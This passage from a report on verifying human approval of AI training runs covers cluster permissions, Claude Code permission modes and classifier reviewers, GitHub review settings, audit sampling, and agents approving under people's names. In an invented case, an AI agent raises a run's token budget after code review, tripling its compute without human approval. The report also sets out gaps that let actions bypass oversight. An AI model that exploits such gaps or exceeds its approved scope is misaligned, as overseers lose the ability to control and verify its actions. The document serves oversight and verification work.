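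**Quotas.** In Kubernetes, a quota limits how many chips a team can use at one time, but not the total number of operations. A team with a quota of 16 H100s could therefore cross the draft treaty's limit of 10²² operations in about a week without exceeding its quota. The inspector would have to calculate the total from the number of chips each job used and how long it ran.

**Admission rules.** After Kubernetes confirms that an account has permission to submit a job, it can check the job against further rules. A lab could write a rule that refuses any job over 1,000 chips unless it carries the number of an approved ticket. This would come closest to the block on unapproved runs that an inspector would want to see. The inspector would need to find out whether the rule looks up the ticket or only checks that somebody typed a number. The lab also chooses whether Kubernetes refuses jobs or lets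 them through when the checking program crashes. A lab that doesn't want a small fault to halt its research has a reason to let them through.

**Temporary grants and emergency access.** Engineers on call sometimes need extra powers, for instance to restart a failed run at night. A lab may give them a stronger role for a few hours or keep an emergency account that bypasses the usual rules. Kubernetes bindings have no expiry date, so a temporary grant becomes permanent unless a person or another program removes it. Once removed, the grant no longer appears in the current settings, so a list of permissions from December would not show that an engineer could launch anything for one night in March.

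Kubernetes can log each request to the cluster with the account, time, action and outcome. It logs nothing until the lab's operators supply a policy that sets what to record and in how much detail. At the lowest level of detail, the log shows that an account created a job but not how many chips the job requested or what code it ran. Administrators can change roles and quotas, and they can often alter the log too, unless the lab copies it to a system they don't control.

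Large runs also leave compute and reservation records. Chan and colleagues expect that labs track their compute closely to manage costs, and they point out that the main training of a large model needs months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Somebody had to agree to the reservation long before the launch. An inspector who finds 20,000 reserved chips and no matching ticket can start by asking who agreed to reserve them. The reservation would not show which model the lab trained on the chips.

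### Agent configurations

Even when an agent has permission to launch jobs on a cluster, its own settings may require it to ask a person first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six permission modes.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking a person | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | It asks a person |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands | It asks a person |
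| Plan | Read files and, in many cases, run commands that an automated reviewer allows | It cannot edit until a person approves its plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to automated checks | An automated reviewer blocks actions it judges too risky |
| Don't ask | Only what the user's rules or scripts allow, plus harmless reading | Claude Code refuses the action |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without safety checks | A few actions still need a person |

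Auto mode matters most here because it replaces most human approvals with automated ones. The automated reviewer is a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's or company's rules, which can allow the action, deny it or require Claude Code to ask a person. If no rule applies, Claude Code normally lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, and sends everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. In an automated session with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on working.

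A command to start a training run would therefore normally go to the classifier. A lab that wants a person to decide can write an "ask" rule for that command, which forces a prompt even in auto and bypass modes. An inspector would hope to find such a rule, but could not rely on a setting's name alone. Anthropic's documentation for people who build their own agents describes an "always ask" policy for custom tools, but in auto, plan or bypass mode, Claude Code can approve a call to such a tool before the developer's own approval step runs.

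Some approval requirements never appear in a settings file. If an engineer types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the engineer lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule and can lose it when shortening a long conversation. The conversation could therefore be the only record of a human approval step.

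The user can change modes mid-session with a keystroke. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, one possible answer approves that command and switches to auto mode. An inspector might therefore find a human approval at 10 a.m. followed by hours of work that no person approved. An agent cannot change its mode through a request in the chat, and in auto mode the classifier also blocks it from sending keystrokes to its own window. Company administrators can turn off auto and bypass modes for everyone, so their central settings are better evidence than the file on one engineer's laptop.

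In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for permission, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures cover users in general, and researchers at a leading lab may be more or less careful. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, so an inspector there should expect a classifier to have reviewed most of the riskier agent actions, and humans to have decided only where the company has added a separate requirement.

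Anthropic describes a log entry for each permission decision in Cowork, its agent for office work. The entry records the tool, the time, whether the request was approved, and whether the decision came from a setting, a script or the user. It also separates a user's temporary decisions from permanent ones, so an inspector could tell a decision about one action from a standing approval.

Claude Code can also produce traces, which link each instruction to the actions that followed it. Anthropic leaves them off by default. When a lab turns them on, they still omit the text of instructions and the details of commands unless the lab enables those too. They do record how long each action waited for a permission decision, so the inspector could learn that an action waited four seconds and then ran, but not what the action was. Labs have good reason to leave out the text and details, since instructions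 and commands can contain passwords and private data.

### The settings on the day of the launch

For each run, the inspector needs the settings in force when it started and a log of the launch. Settings can change, so a lab's requirement in December that the director approve every large job does not show that the same rule applied to a run that started in March. Settings also show only what was possible, so an agent's permission to launch jobs does not show that it launched any.

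An inspector can partly reconstruct old review settings on GitHub by starting with today's settings and working backwards through the changes in the audit log. The log records changes to the number of required approvals, the list of people who can bypass the rules, and whether later commits cancel an approval. One entry records whether the review requirement was off, applied to everyone except administrators, or applied to everyone.

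The log entry for the number of required approvals has one field for the number and none for the previous value. If the lab now requires two approvals and the only change in the log dates from June, the inspector can't tell from the log how many it required in March. An earlier log entry or a saved copy of the settings would show the March number.

The earlier entry may be gone. GitHub's audit log covers the last 180 days, according to agenticlately's *GH-600 Study Prep*, a study guide that quotes GitHub's documentation. An inspector who arrives in December could not read the entries for March unless the lab had exported them. An agreement would therefore have to require regular exports from the day it took effect. Scher suggests another safeguard, a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code for later audit. A lab could keep its settings in the same ledger, so that an inspector could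 detect later changes to them.

A setting's effect can change even when a lab leaves it alone, as could have happened on GitHub between May and July 2023. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only towards the pull request it was submitted against. GitHub also extended the option for cancelling outdated approvals to cover changes to the shared code on which a pull request was based. GitHub warned that it might dismiss some older approvals as it introduced the changes, so a dismissed approval from that time doesn't show that a reviewer changed their mind.

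Claude Code changed in a similar way on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions. If a subscriber had never chosen a mode, the same empty settings file meant that a person answered the questions in July but a classifier answered them by September. Enterprise and API customers stayed in manual mode at first. The inspector would need the account type and software version as well as the file.

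Claude Code settings files are easy to misread. The value "default" means manual mode, even where the built-in default is auto. If a project's shared settings file sets the mode to "auto", Claude Code ignores that setting. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest "allow" rules but leaves them in the file, so the file lists permissions that are not in force.

The simplest remedy is to save the roles, admission rules, agents' modes and software versions with each large run when it starts. The inspector could then read these settings instead of reconstructing them months later.

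### Approvals given outside any system

The director may approve the flagship run in a meeting, and an engineer may then start it without anyone recording the director's approval. Records may be least complete for the largest runs, because senior people often decide those in conversation. A three-hour discussion among executives about a successor run might leave only a calendar entry, while a junior engineer's approval of a spelling correction is recorded with an exact time and a commit identifier.

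Minutes, slides, emails and chat messages can fill some of these gaps. Scher includes meeting notes among the records labs might have to keep for inspectors. He considers such records weaker evidence than on-site auditors, and suggests checking them against things outsiders can verify, such as product releases.

If the director wrote "looks good, go ahead" in chat at 4:12 p.m., the inspector has to work out which of the plans under discussion she meant and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Some companies also delete old chat messages on a schedule. A note in the ticket such as "director approved in Monday's meeting" is useful if the ticket's history shows that someone wrote it before the launch, but of little use if someone added it the week the inspector announced a visit.

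People also approve steps in conversation with the agent. An engineer might type "yes, start the run", and Claude Code saves the conversation in a file on the engineer's computer. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier in auto mode has blocked agents from writing to these files, but the engineer can still edit or delete them, and they may be lost when the company replaces the laptop.

An inspector should not treat a missing record as proof that nobody approved an action. Suppose a lab took 50 consequential actions. Tickets show that a human approved 40 of them, staff remember a meeting about another seven, and logs show that the last three started with no human decision. Reporting only that 80% were approved would suggest that the other ten went ahead without approval. Accepting staff's memory of the seven would raise the share to 94%, but it would also let any lab fill gaps in its records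 by recalling a meeting. It would be fairer to report the seven separately as unresolved.

An agreement could prevent most of these cases by requiring approvers to enter their decisions in the ticket themselves before the launch and to identify the exact version of the plan. People could still decide in a meeting. If the entry were missing, the lab would be at fault for that alone, and the inspector would not have to determine what someone said months earlier.

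The table shows what each record can contribute, assuming nobody has falsified it. No one has measured how often gaps occur in these records at AI labs, so the last column gives the most likely innocent gap for each.

| Record | What it establishes | What it cannot establish | Likely innocent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Which account changed the status, when, and usually what the request contained at that time | That the person who changed the status made the decision | The director agreed in a meeting or chat, and a colleague updated the ticket later or forgot to |
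| Code review | Which version of the code an account approved, and when | That anyone agreed to train a model with it | Someone made a small correction after the approval |
| Launch permissions | Which accounts could start a job | Who started it, or whether anyone agreed | Someone removed a temporary grant, so it no longer appears |
| Cluster log | Which account started a job, and when | Who decided that it should start | The operators kept only the most basic entries |
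| Agent configuration | Which actions needed a person under the saved settings | Which mode a particular session used | An engineer switched modes during the session, or an update changed the default |
| Agent log | Whether a setting, a script or a user allowed an action | Whether the user considered it | The lab never turned on detailed logging |

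## Tracing a training run back to the people who approved it

Each of these records covers one part of what happened. To find out whether a person approved a particular training run, an inspector has to link these records into an approval chain, a series that leads from an action back to the people who authorised it. Financial auditors have spent decades checking whether somebody approved a payment before it went out, and much of their method also applies to training runs.

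### Starting from the run

A lab can export its approved tickets in an afternoon, but an inspector who starts from them will miss any run that never had a ticket. Suppose the inspector picks 50 tickets, finds a real decision by the research director behind each, and reports that everything is in order. The lab may also have started 500 runs without tickets, and the inspector would have missed them however many tickets they read.

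Auditors face the same difficulty with sales that a company made but never recorded. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, warns that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that contains the missing items. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a shipping log in its *Financial Audit Manual*. The auditor picks shipments from the log and checks that each appears in the accounts as revenue. To find entries that should not be in the accounts, the auditor works in the opposite direction, picking an expense from the ledger and looking for the invoice that supports it.

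At an AI lab, the cluster's job log takes the place of the shipping log. The inspector picks a job from the log and looks for the decision that authorised it. Inspectors should spend most of their time on this test because it finds unapproved runs.

An inspector can work from authorisation to event by picking an approved ticket and looking for the jobs that relied on it. This can reveal reuse, such as seven jobs that all carry the number of a ticket that approved one run. Someone who checked those jobs one at a time would find an approved ticket each time and might miss the reuse. The inspector may also find an approved ticket for a large run but no matching job. The lab may have dropped the plan, or it may have done the run on a cluster that it left off its list.

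### From the job to the decision

The inspector should write down what counts as a failure before opening any files. For payments, GAO suggests "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual". For training runs, a failure could be any run above the compute limit that started before someone with the power to refuse it had approved its code, data and size. If the inspector waits for the results before defining failure, the lab will argue about the definition with particular runs in mind.

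The inspector then takes one run and works backwards:

1. In the job log, find the account that started the run, the start time, the code version, the number of chips and how long they ran. Treat restarts from the same saved copy as one run.
2. In the codebase, open that version and read the settings for the model's size, data and length of training. Check them against the launch command, which can override what is in the files.
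3. Find the pull request that brought this version into the shared code. Compare the commit that the reviewer approved with the commit that ran, and read whatever changed in between.
4. Find the ticket and recover its description as it stood at the moment of approval. Compare the run it describes with the run in the job log.
5. Look up which role allowed the account to start the job, who granted that role, and whether a quota or an admission rule applied.
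6. Look up the agent configuration in force at the launch. If it required a stop for a person, find that person's answer in the agent's log.

At each step, the inspector compares times to check whether the decision came before the launch, and compares content to check whether the decision was about the run that took place.

Times from different systems should be converted to the same time zone before they are compared, because one system may use Pacific time and another Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Suppose a code review is timestamped 11:20 and the job log records the launch at 14:10. If both are in the same time zone, the review came almost three hours before the launch. If the review is in Pacific Daylight Time and the log is in UTC, the job started about four hours before the review.

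The link between a training job and its approval ticket is often the hardest to establish. If a lab requires every job to carry a ticket number, a script can find the ticket in seconds. Otherwise the inspector has to match jobs to tickets by model name, date and size, and may be unable to tell apart two similar runs from the same week.

The inspector needs to find a human decision that covers the whole run, and uses the other links to establish that the run in the log is the one that person meant to approve. A mismatch between records is not always a failure. If the director approved a run on 6 trillion tokens and an engineer corrected the code that afternoon to match, the last commit differs from the reviewed one, but the director's decision still covers the run. If a rule requires two decisions, such as one from the research director and one from the head of safety, the inspector needs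 to find both. The PCAOB has auditors treat such a combination as a single procedure, which fails if either part is missing.

### Four possible results

After following the chain, the inspector can put the run into one of four classes:

- *Approved*: a person with the power to refuse agreed to the run before it started, and the run matches what they agreed to, apart from changes that the approval allowed.
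- *Approved in part*: a person agreed to an earlier version of the run or to some of what it did, and the records show that nobody agreed to the rest.
- *Not approved*: the records are complete enough to show that no person agreed to the run.
- *Undetermined*: records are missing or contradict each other, and the inspector cannot tell.

At this stage, "approved" means only that the records link up, and the approval may still be a rubber stamp.

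The hardest distinction to draw is between "not approved" and "undetermined". In one of its auditing standards, PCAOB says that a payment with no sign of the required approval may still have been properly authorised. Yet under the same standard, auditors should ordinarily count an item as a failure if they cannot test it. AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, requires them to do so.

The two positions are compatible because the auditor is testing whether a company's approval process works, and cannot rely on a process that leaves no evidence. For an inspector at a lab, an undetermined run is a failure of record-keeping but not yet a failure of approval. If the inspector treated the two failures as the same, a rival government could present a filing error as a secret training run, and a lab that had trained a model in secret could claim it had only misfiled the records.

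Before concluding "undetermined", the inspector should look for evidence outside the ticket system. Interviews can help, but under GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditing computer systems, testimony alone is not sufficient. If the director remembers agreeing to a run and sent an email about it that morning, her memory and the email together may be enough to show that she approved it.

### An invented run, traced in full

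The following case is invented, but every step is possible with ordinary software. A lab plans to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 512 H100 chips.

| Time | Record | What happened | Length of training in the plan or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:30 | Ticket | The research director approves the run | 2 trillion tokens |
| Tuesday, 11:20 | Code review | An engineer approves the code for the run | 2 trillion tokens |
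| Tuesday, 12:40 | Commit history | An AI agent adds two commits, one renaming a log file and one raising the token budget | 6 trillion tokens |
| Tuesday, 13:55 | Pull request | GitHub merges the code automatically | 6 trillion tokens |
| Tuesday, 14:10 | Job log | A service account starts the job under the team's quarterly quota | 6 trillion tokens |

An inspector who started from the approvals might see nothing wrong. The director approved the ticket, the engineer approved the pull request, and the team received a quota, all before the launch. The job also carries the right ticket number.

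The inspector starts from the job, opens the code version in the log, and finds a budget of 6 trillion tokens. The pull request contains that version, but the engineer approved one from two commits earlier. One of the later commits renamed a log file, which was harmless, but the other tripled the length of training. The lab had not set GitHub to cancel approvals when code changes, so the engineer's approval was still valid at 13:55 and the merge went ahead.

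The inspector then checks the ticket. Its description still gives 2 trillion tokens, and its history contains no edits after Monday, so the director could not have seen the larger figure there.

The remaining approval is the quota. At the start of the quarter, the head of computing gave the team standing approval to use up to a certain number of chips at once. The longer run uses the same 512 chips for about 24 days instead of eight, so it never exceeds the quota. For the first week, someone watching the cluster couldn't distinguish it from the run the director approved.

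The service account had permission to start jobs, and the agent's configuration let it edit any file in the project and required a person's approval only before it deleted data. Neither record contains a human decision about the longer run. Three people made decisions about a shorter run, an earlier version of the code, and the number of chips, but none of them approved the longer run.

At six operations per parameter per token, the run as approved would have needed about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and the actual run needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the first would require outside approval and the second would be illegal.

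The director approved a short run of 2 trillion tokens, not the first third of a longer one. Developers commonly shrink the size of each update to the model gradually over the planned length of a run, so after 2 trillion tokens, a model partway through a long run is in a different state from one that has just finished a short run. It would therefore be a weak defence for the lab to say that the director had at least approved the first 2 trillion tokens.

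The inspector should class the run as approved in part. If the director had sent a message between 12:40 and 14:10 agreeing to 6 trillion tokens, the run would count as approved. If the lab had deleted the ticket's earlier versions, the inspector might not know what the director had seen, and the run's approval would be undetermined.

GAO also expects auditors to investigate the cause of each failure. Here one GitHub setting caused much of the trouble, and it applied to every pull request on that branch. The inspector should therefore search for other runs whose code changed between review and merge, since some may have the same fault.

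### The approved share

Once every run has a class, the inspector can calculate the share of consequential runs that people approved. If *N* is the number of consequential runs, *A* the number approved and *U* the number undetermined, the share is at least *A*/*N* (if people approved none of the undetermined runs) and at most (*A* + *U*)/*N* (if they approved all of them).

Suppose a lab started 400 such runs in a year, and the inspector finds that 310 were approved, 40 were not, and 50 are undetermined. Partly approved runs count among the 40, because no human decision covers everything they did, though the inspector should also list them separately. The approved share is between 77.5% (310/400) and 90% (360/400), depending on how many of the 50 undetermined runs were approved.

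The inspector has examined all 400 runs, so this range is not a statistical margin of error. The entire gap of 12.5 percentage points comes from missing or conflicting records, and better record-keeping would narrow it.

Whether the 50 are worth pursuing depends on the approved share the agreement requires. GAO lets auditors skip unexamined items if counting them all as failures would not change the conclusion. If the agreement required an approved share of 75%, the lab would pass even if all 50 were counted as unapproved. If it required 80%, the inspector would have to confirm human approval for at least ten of the 50 before passing the lab.

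Counting runs gives a small experiment the same weight as a run that trains a successor, so the inspector should also calculate the approved share by compute. If the 310 approved runs used 50% of the compute, the 40 unapproved runs 45% and the 50 undetermined runs 5%, the approved share by compute is between 50% and 55%.

| | Approved | Not approved | Undetermined | Approved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
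| Number of runs | 310 | 40 | 50 | 77.5% to 90% |
| Share of compute | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% to 55% |

The same lab looks much worse by this measure. Its unapproved runs average about seven times the size of its approved ones, so people are approving the small runs and missing many of the large ones. For an agreement about successor models, those missed large runs matter more than the figure of 77.5%.

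A lab could also raise its share of approved runs without changing anything important. If it launched another 400 tiny runs and had a manager approve each one, between 710 and 760 of 800 runs would be approved, or 89% to 95%. The share by compute would barely change. The inspector needs to report both figures, and to count separately any actions that use almost no compute, such as edits to agents' permissions.

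### How many runs to examine

Following one chain might take an inspector an hour to several days, so examining every run by hand may not be practical. GAO notes that automated tools can test every item in a population. For each of the 400 runs, a script could compare the reviewed commit with the one that ran and flag any mismatch. An inspector would still have to read the changes and compare the ticket with the run, but could do this for a random sample.

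Suppose that a fraction *p* of all runs lack a proper approval. A run drawn at random is then free of fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the inspector draws *n* runs from a large number, the chance that all of them are free of fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The inspector wants this to be at least *c*, the chosen level of confidence:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *c*

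Moving the terms around gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sample that will do:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a failure rate of 5% and a confidence of 95%, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 runs.

Auditors use nearly the same number. GAO asks for at least 58 items when it has little faith in an organisation's controls, which gives 94.9% confidence by the formula. PCAOB uses 60 in its example. Bodkin and colleagues published a table for their comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it. A failure in these audits means they couldn't explain it, but the arithmetic is the same. The 95% column below is calculated from the formula, and the other figures come from their table.

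| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

A small random sample is enough to detect a widespread breakdown in approval. If a quarter of a lab's runs have no proper approval, 17 randomly chosen runs will almost certainly include at least one of them. Rare failures take a much larger sample to find. For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 299 runs at 95% confidence.

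Finding no failures in 59 runs is good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but a 4% rate across 10,000 runs would still mean 400 unapproved runs. A single failure is harder to interpret. GAO publishes larger sample sizes for auditors who expect a few failures. At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, a sample of 45 with no failures gives the same assurance as 78 with one or 105 with two. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. Otherwise, an auditor under pressure could respond to each failure by adding runs until the rate looked acceptable.

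The formula slightly overestimates how many runs the inspector must check when there are few to choose from, because each run the inspector clears raises the chance that the next one is unapproved. If 20 of 400 runs are unapproved, checking 55 is enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one.

Nuclear inspectors plan their samples in much the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency first works out how many items would have to be defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a bomb would need. Its measure, which Krieger and Burr describe in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, is the chance of finding at least one defective item if that many are defective.

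An AI agreement could use this method to catch a lab that split a job the size of DeepSeek-R1 into about 400 small runs. If the lab hid those runs, unapproved, in a list of 5,000, the failure rate would be 8%, and the inspector would need to check 36 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This gives a reason for choosing 8%, whereas the auditors' 5% is largely a convention.

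Random sampling is a poor way to check the runs that matter most. If a lab had 400 runs and one of them trained its next flagship model, a random sample of 59 would miss it 85% of the time. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually when they cannot justify the risk of leaving it out, for instance because an error in that item alone could exceed what they can tolerate. One unapproved run that trained a successor model would meet that test under almost any agreement.

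The inspector should therefore examine all of the largest runs and every declared successor, which are few enough to check in full, and sample from the rest. If the 20 largest of 400 runs used 60% of the compute, the inspector could check those 20 and a sample of 59 others, and would know exactly how much of that 60% had human approval. The estimate for the other 380 runs should use only the sample of 59, because the lab may well treat large runs differently.

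Failures tend to come in clusters, for example when somebody switches off an approval rule for a few days, so an inspector should draw runs at random from the whole quarter rather than examine the same number from one convenient week. If all of a quarter's unapproved runs fell in one week, an inspector who picked a single week out of 13 would have less than an 8% chance of finding any.

Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors select runs based on warning signs, an approach they think becomes important when failures are rare. An auditor might pick runs that began at night or whose code changed after review. Checking these runs is more likely to uncover a violation, but the results are a poor guide to the lab as a whole. If six of ten suspicious runs lack approval, the auditor has found six violations but can't conclude that 60% of the lab's runs are unapproved.

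An auditor can also rely on a single sample only if the lab approves all runs the same way. If one team uses tickets and another uses chat, GAO would have the auditor treat them as separate populations and sample each. A lab with four processes might then need four samples of 59.

### Why the list of runs has to be complete

These calculations assume that the inspector has a list of every consequential run. A run missing from the list cannot enter the sample, whether the inspector draws 59 runs or 399. Missing runs also distort the approved share. If the lab in the earlier example had left another 100 unapproved runs off its list of 400, the true share by number would be between 62% and 72%, but the inspector would still report 77.5% to 90%.

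An engineer may leave training runs off a list without meaning to. Asked for "all training runs", the engineer might query the job log for runs with the status "completed". This leaves out any run that crashed or that somebody stopped, including one that trained for three weeks and saved a usable model. GAO tells auditors to check the settings that management used to extract a list before they draw a sample from it. An inspector should likewise read the query, or preferably write it.

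The inspector also needs a total from another source to compare with the list, because checking the query does not help if the log itself is incomplete. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the listed training runs account for 26 million, serving models to users for 11 million, and idle time and repairs for 4 million, then 2.2 million chip-hours, about 5% of the total, are unexplained.

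If 16 H100s can carry out 10²² operations in a week, the 2.2 million chip-hours in the five per cent gap are enough for about 8 × 10²⁴, twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. An inspector who ignored the gap could miss a training run far above the draft treaty's limit. The lab may have a good explanation, such as slow networking or failed jobs that nobody logged, but should have to support it with records.

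The total is more convincing if it does not come from the research team. GAO generally considers data from outside an organisation more reliable than the organisation's own, and it prefers internal figures from people who do not keep the accounts being examined. For a lab, outside data could include electricity bills, cloud providers' invoices, or the chip manufacturer's delivery records. The cloud invoices are especially important because jobs run on chips rented elsewhere will not appear in the log of the lab's own cluster.

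Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking that a lab's declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and establishing that no hidden ones exist. They suggest that power meters and similar sensors could provide an independent estimate of total compute at known data centres. Parts of that technology do not exist yet, and they expect that a determined government could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal those people are.

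An auditor embedded at the lab can avoid some of this reconstruction. Bodkin and colleagues want such auditors to receive alerts before major approval points, such as large-scale training, and to see how the lab divides its research compute. An auditor could then list large runs as they begin, which would make it difficult for the lab to drop one from the list months later.

A lab's records will not reveal a data centre that the inspector does not know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, and knows of no method that could reliably find every small cluster in the world. He thinks inspectors could partly address this by reviewing the code of each large run for undeclared methods, because a group with a small secret cluster would probably want to use its discoveries on a large one, which inspectors are more likely to be monitoring.

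The same review would help an inspector trace approvals. Suppose the flagship run uses a new optimiser and its approval is in order. The list should then contain the smaller runs that tested the optimiser first. If it contains none, the inspector should ask where the tests took place.

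## Telling a person's approval from a software approval

An approval chain often ends with a name in a log, such as the research director's name beside the word "approved". The name only identifies an account, which software can use as well as its owner. In a lab with many AI agents, software can record approvals under a person's name every day without anyone meaning to mislead an inspector.

### How a name gets into the approver field

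Approvals from service accounts are the easiest to identify, because a lab normally knows which logins belong to software. If a script uses a service account to mark a ticket "approved" once a budget check passes, an inspector with a list of those accounts can see that no person did it. Approvals from automatic rules are harder to spot. A manager might set up a ticket system to approve every request under $5,000, and some systems would then put the manager's name on each one. The manager approved the whole class in advance and may never have seen a particular request.

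Drug inspectors have dealt with shared logins for years. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that in February 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Biochem Laboratories, where all employees used one username and password. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers allows shared accounts for viewing data but not for reviewing another person's work, because the manufacturer must be able to trace that review to a specific individual. Approving a training run is similar to reviewing someone's work, so an AI agreement could use much the same rule.

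A newer problem is that agents often work under their user's name. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w (2026) describes a pull request with 338 lines of code written by Claude Code. The project merged it in January 2026, and kody-w found out weeks later. The description disclosed that Claude Code had generated the change, but the author field gave kody-w's name because Git, which tracks versions of code, copies it from the settings on the user's computer. An author field in Git is therefore even weaker evidence than the name of a logged-in account.

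Agents can put their users' names on tickets and messages too. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes tasks that Claude Code runs on a schedule without approval prompts. Whatever a routine does through its owner's linked accounts appears under the owner's name. If the research director has a routine that updates tickets overnight, the ticket history may show her changing a status at 3 a.m.

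An inspector can also mistake a person's approval for a software approval. Anthropic offers a version of Claude that works inside Slack, a workplace chat program. In a shared channel it normally acts through service accounts, while in a private conversation it uses the person's own accounts for most things. Suppose the director decides to approve the flagship run and asks Claude to update the ticket. If she types the request in a channel, the ticket will probably show a software account, and if she types it in a private message, it will show her name. She made the same decision either way, but an inspector who looked only at names would accept one and reject the other. The Slack conversation would show that she made the decision, so the inspector should ask for it before classing the run as unapproved.

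AI reviewers can now approve changes. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, used to leave only comments on pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators could let Copilot's approvals count towards the number a change needs. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Copilot reviews under its own bot account, so an inspector who opens the list of reviews can identify it. But someone who sees only that a pull request has its two required approvals could easily assume that two people gave them.

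### How common automated approval has become

Some software companies had already built their own AI approval systems. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, said in April 2026 that AI approved just over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the AI evaluated 60% of all pull requests, so it approved about a third of those it evaluated. In the first four weeks after a small pilot, 497 changes went through without a person writing or reviewing the code.

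The share is higher at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers a codebase with more than 400 pull requests a week, so an agent approves and merges at least 230 of them. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* and Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describe similar systems at two more companies. These companies all chose to publish their results, so they are probably not typical.

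The earlier figure of more than one in five code reviews on GitHub covers a much larger group, but it measures how often AI takes part in code review, not how often it replaces the human decision. It refers to reviews by Copilot alone as of March 2026, when over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. None of those reviews counted as an approval towards a merge, because GitHub had not yet introduced that option. Since August, Copilot has also been able to automatically review changes written by bots (GitHub, 2026).

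Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its internal pull requests. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product whose code is written entirely by agents. Over five months, a team that began with three engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but did not have to, and agents often merged their own work. None of these figures covers approvals of training runs, which a lab may treat quite differently from product changes.

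The companies limit what AI may approve. Intercom's reviewer turns down large changes, and Vercel requires a person for anything its AI classifier marks as high risk, such as changes to payments, security or infrastructure. But at an AI lab, a small code change can have large effects. Raising a run's token budget from 2 trillion to 6 trillion might take one line, and Vercel's classifier treats a change as low risk if it finds no sign of danger in the code. A good reviewer can catch problems in small changes. Intercom's once flagged a one-line text edit because it contradicted a check elsewhere in the codebase. A lab would still have to make sure its reviewer recognised the settings that control training.

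Passing a commercial audit also doesn't prove that a lab's approvals came from people. Intercom labels and logs every AI approval, and checked with its auditors that this evidence met their standards. Vercel points out that such standards require a consistent, documented process for approving changes, but don't specifically require a person to review each one. A lab could therefore pass the audit with no human reviewers. The labels are still useful, because an inspector can separate AI approvals from human ones with a simple search.

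### How strong the evidence of a person is

When an approval carries a person's name, the inspector needs to know what the lab's systems checked before accepting it. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The system accepted the approval as coming from that account | Whether a person or software was using the account |
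| Login session | Software in a logged-in session sent the approval | Whether anyone was at the keyboard at that moment |
| Device | The approval came from a particular machine | Who or what was operating the machine |
| Physical key that needs a touch | Someone was present and touched the key | Who it was, and whether they had read anything |
| Identity check when signing, such as a PIN or fingerprint | Someone who could unlock the key was present | Whether anyone else could unlock it, and whether the person considered the request |

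Systems usually rely on a login session to identify who clicked "approve." NIST, the US standards agency, defines a session as a link between a service and the software a person is running. If the director logs in at 9 a.m. and her account approves a run at 4:30 p.m., the session shows only that the approval came from software she had logged in with. An agent working in her browser could have sent it. Requiring a new login for each action would give better evidence that a person approved it, but NIST warns that constant requests lead people to find workarounds.

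A device is better evidence if it holds a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. Some keys sync across a person's phone and laptops, so they don't identify a single device. Even a key locked to the director's laptop cannot show whether she or an agent running on it gave the approval.

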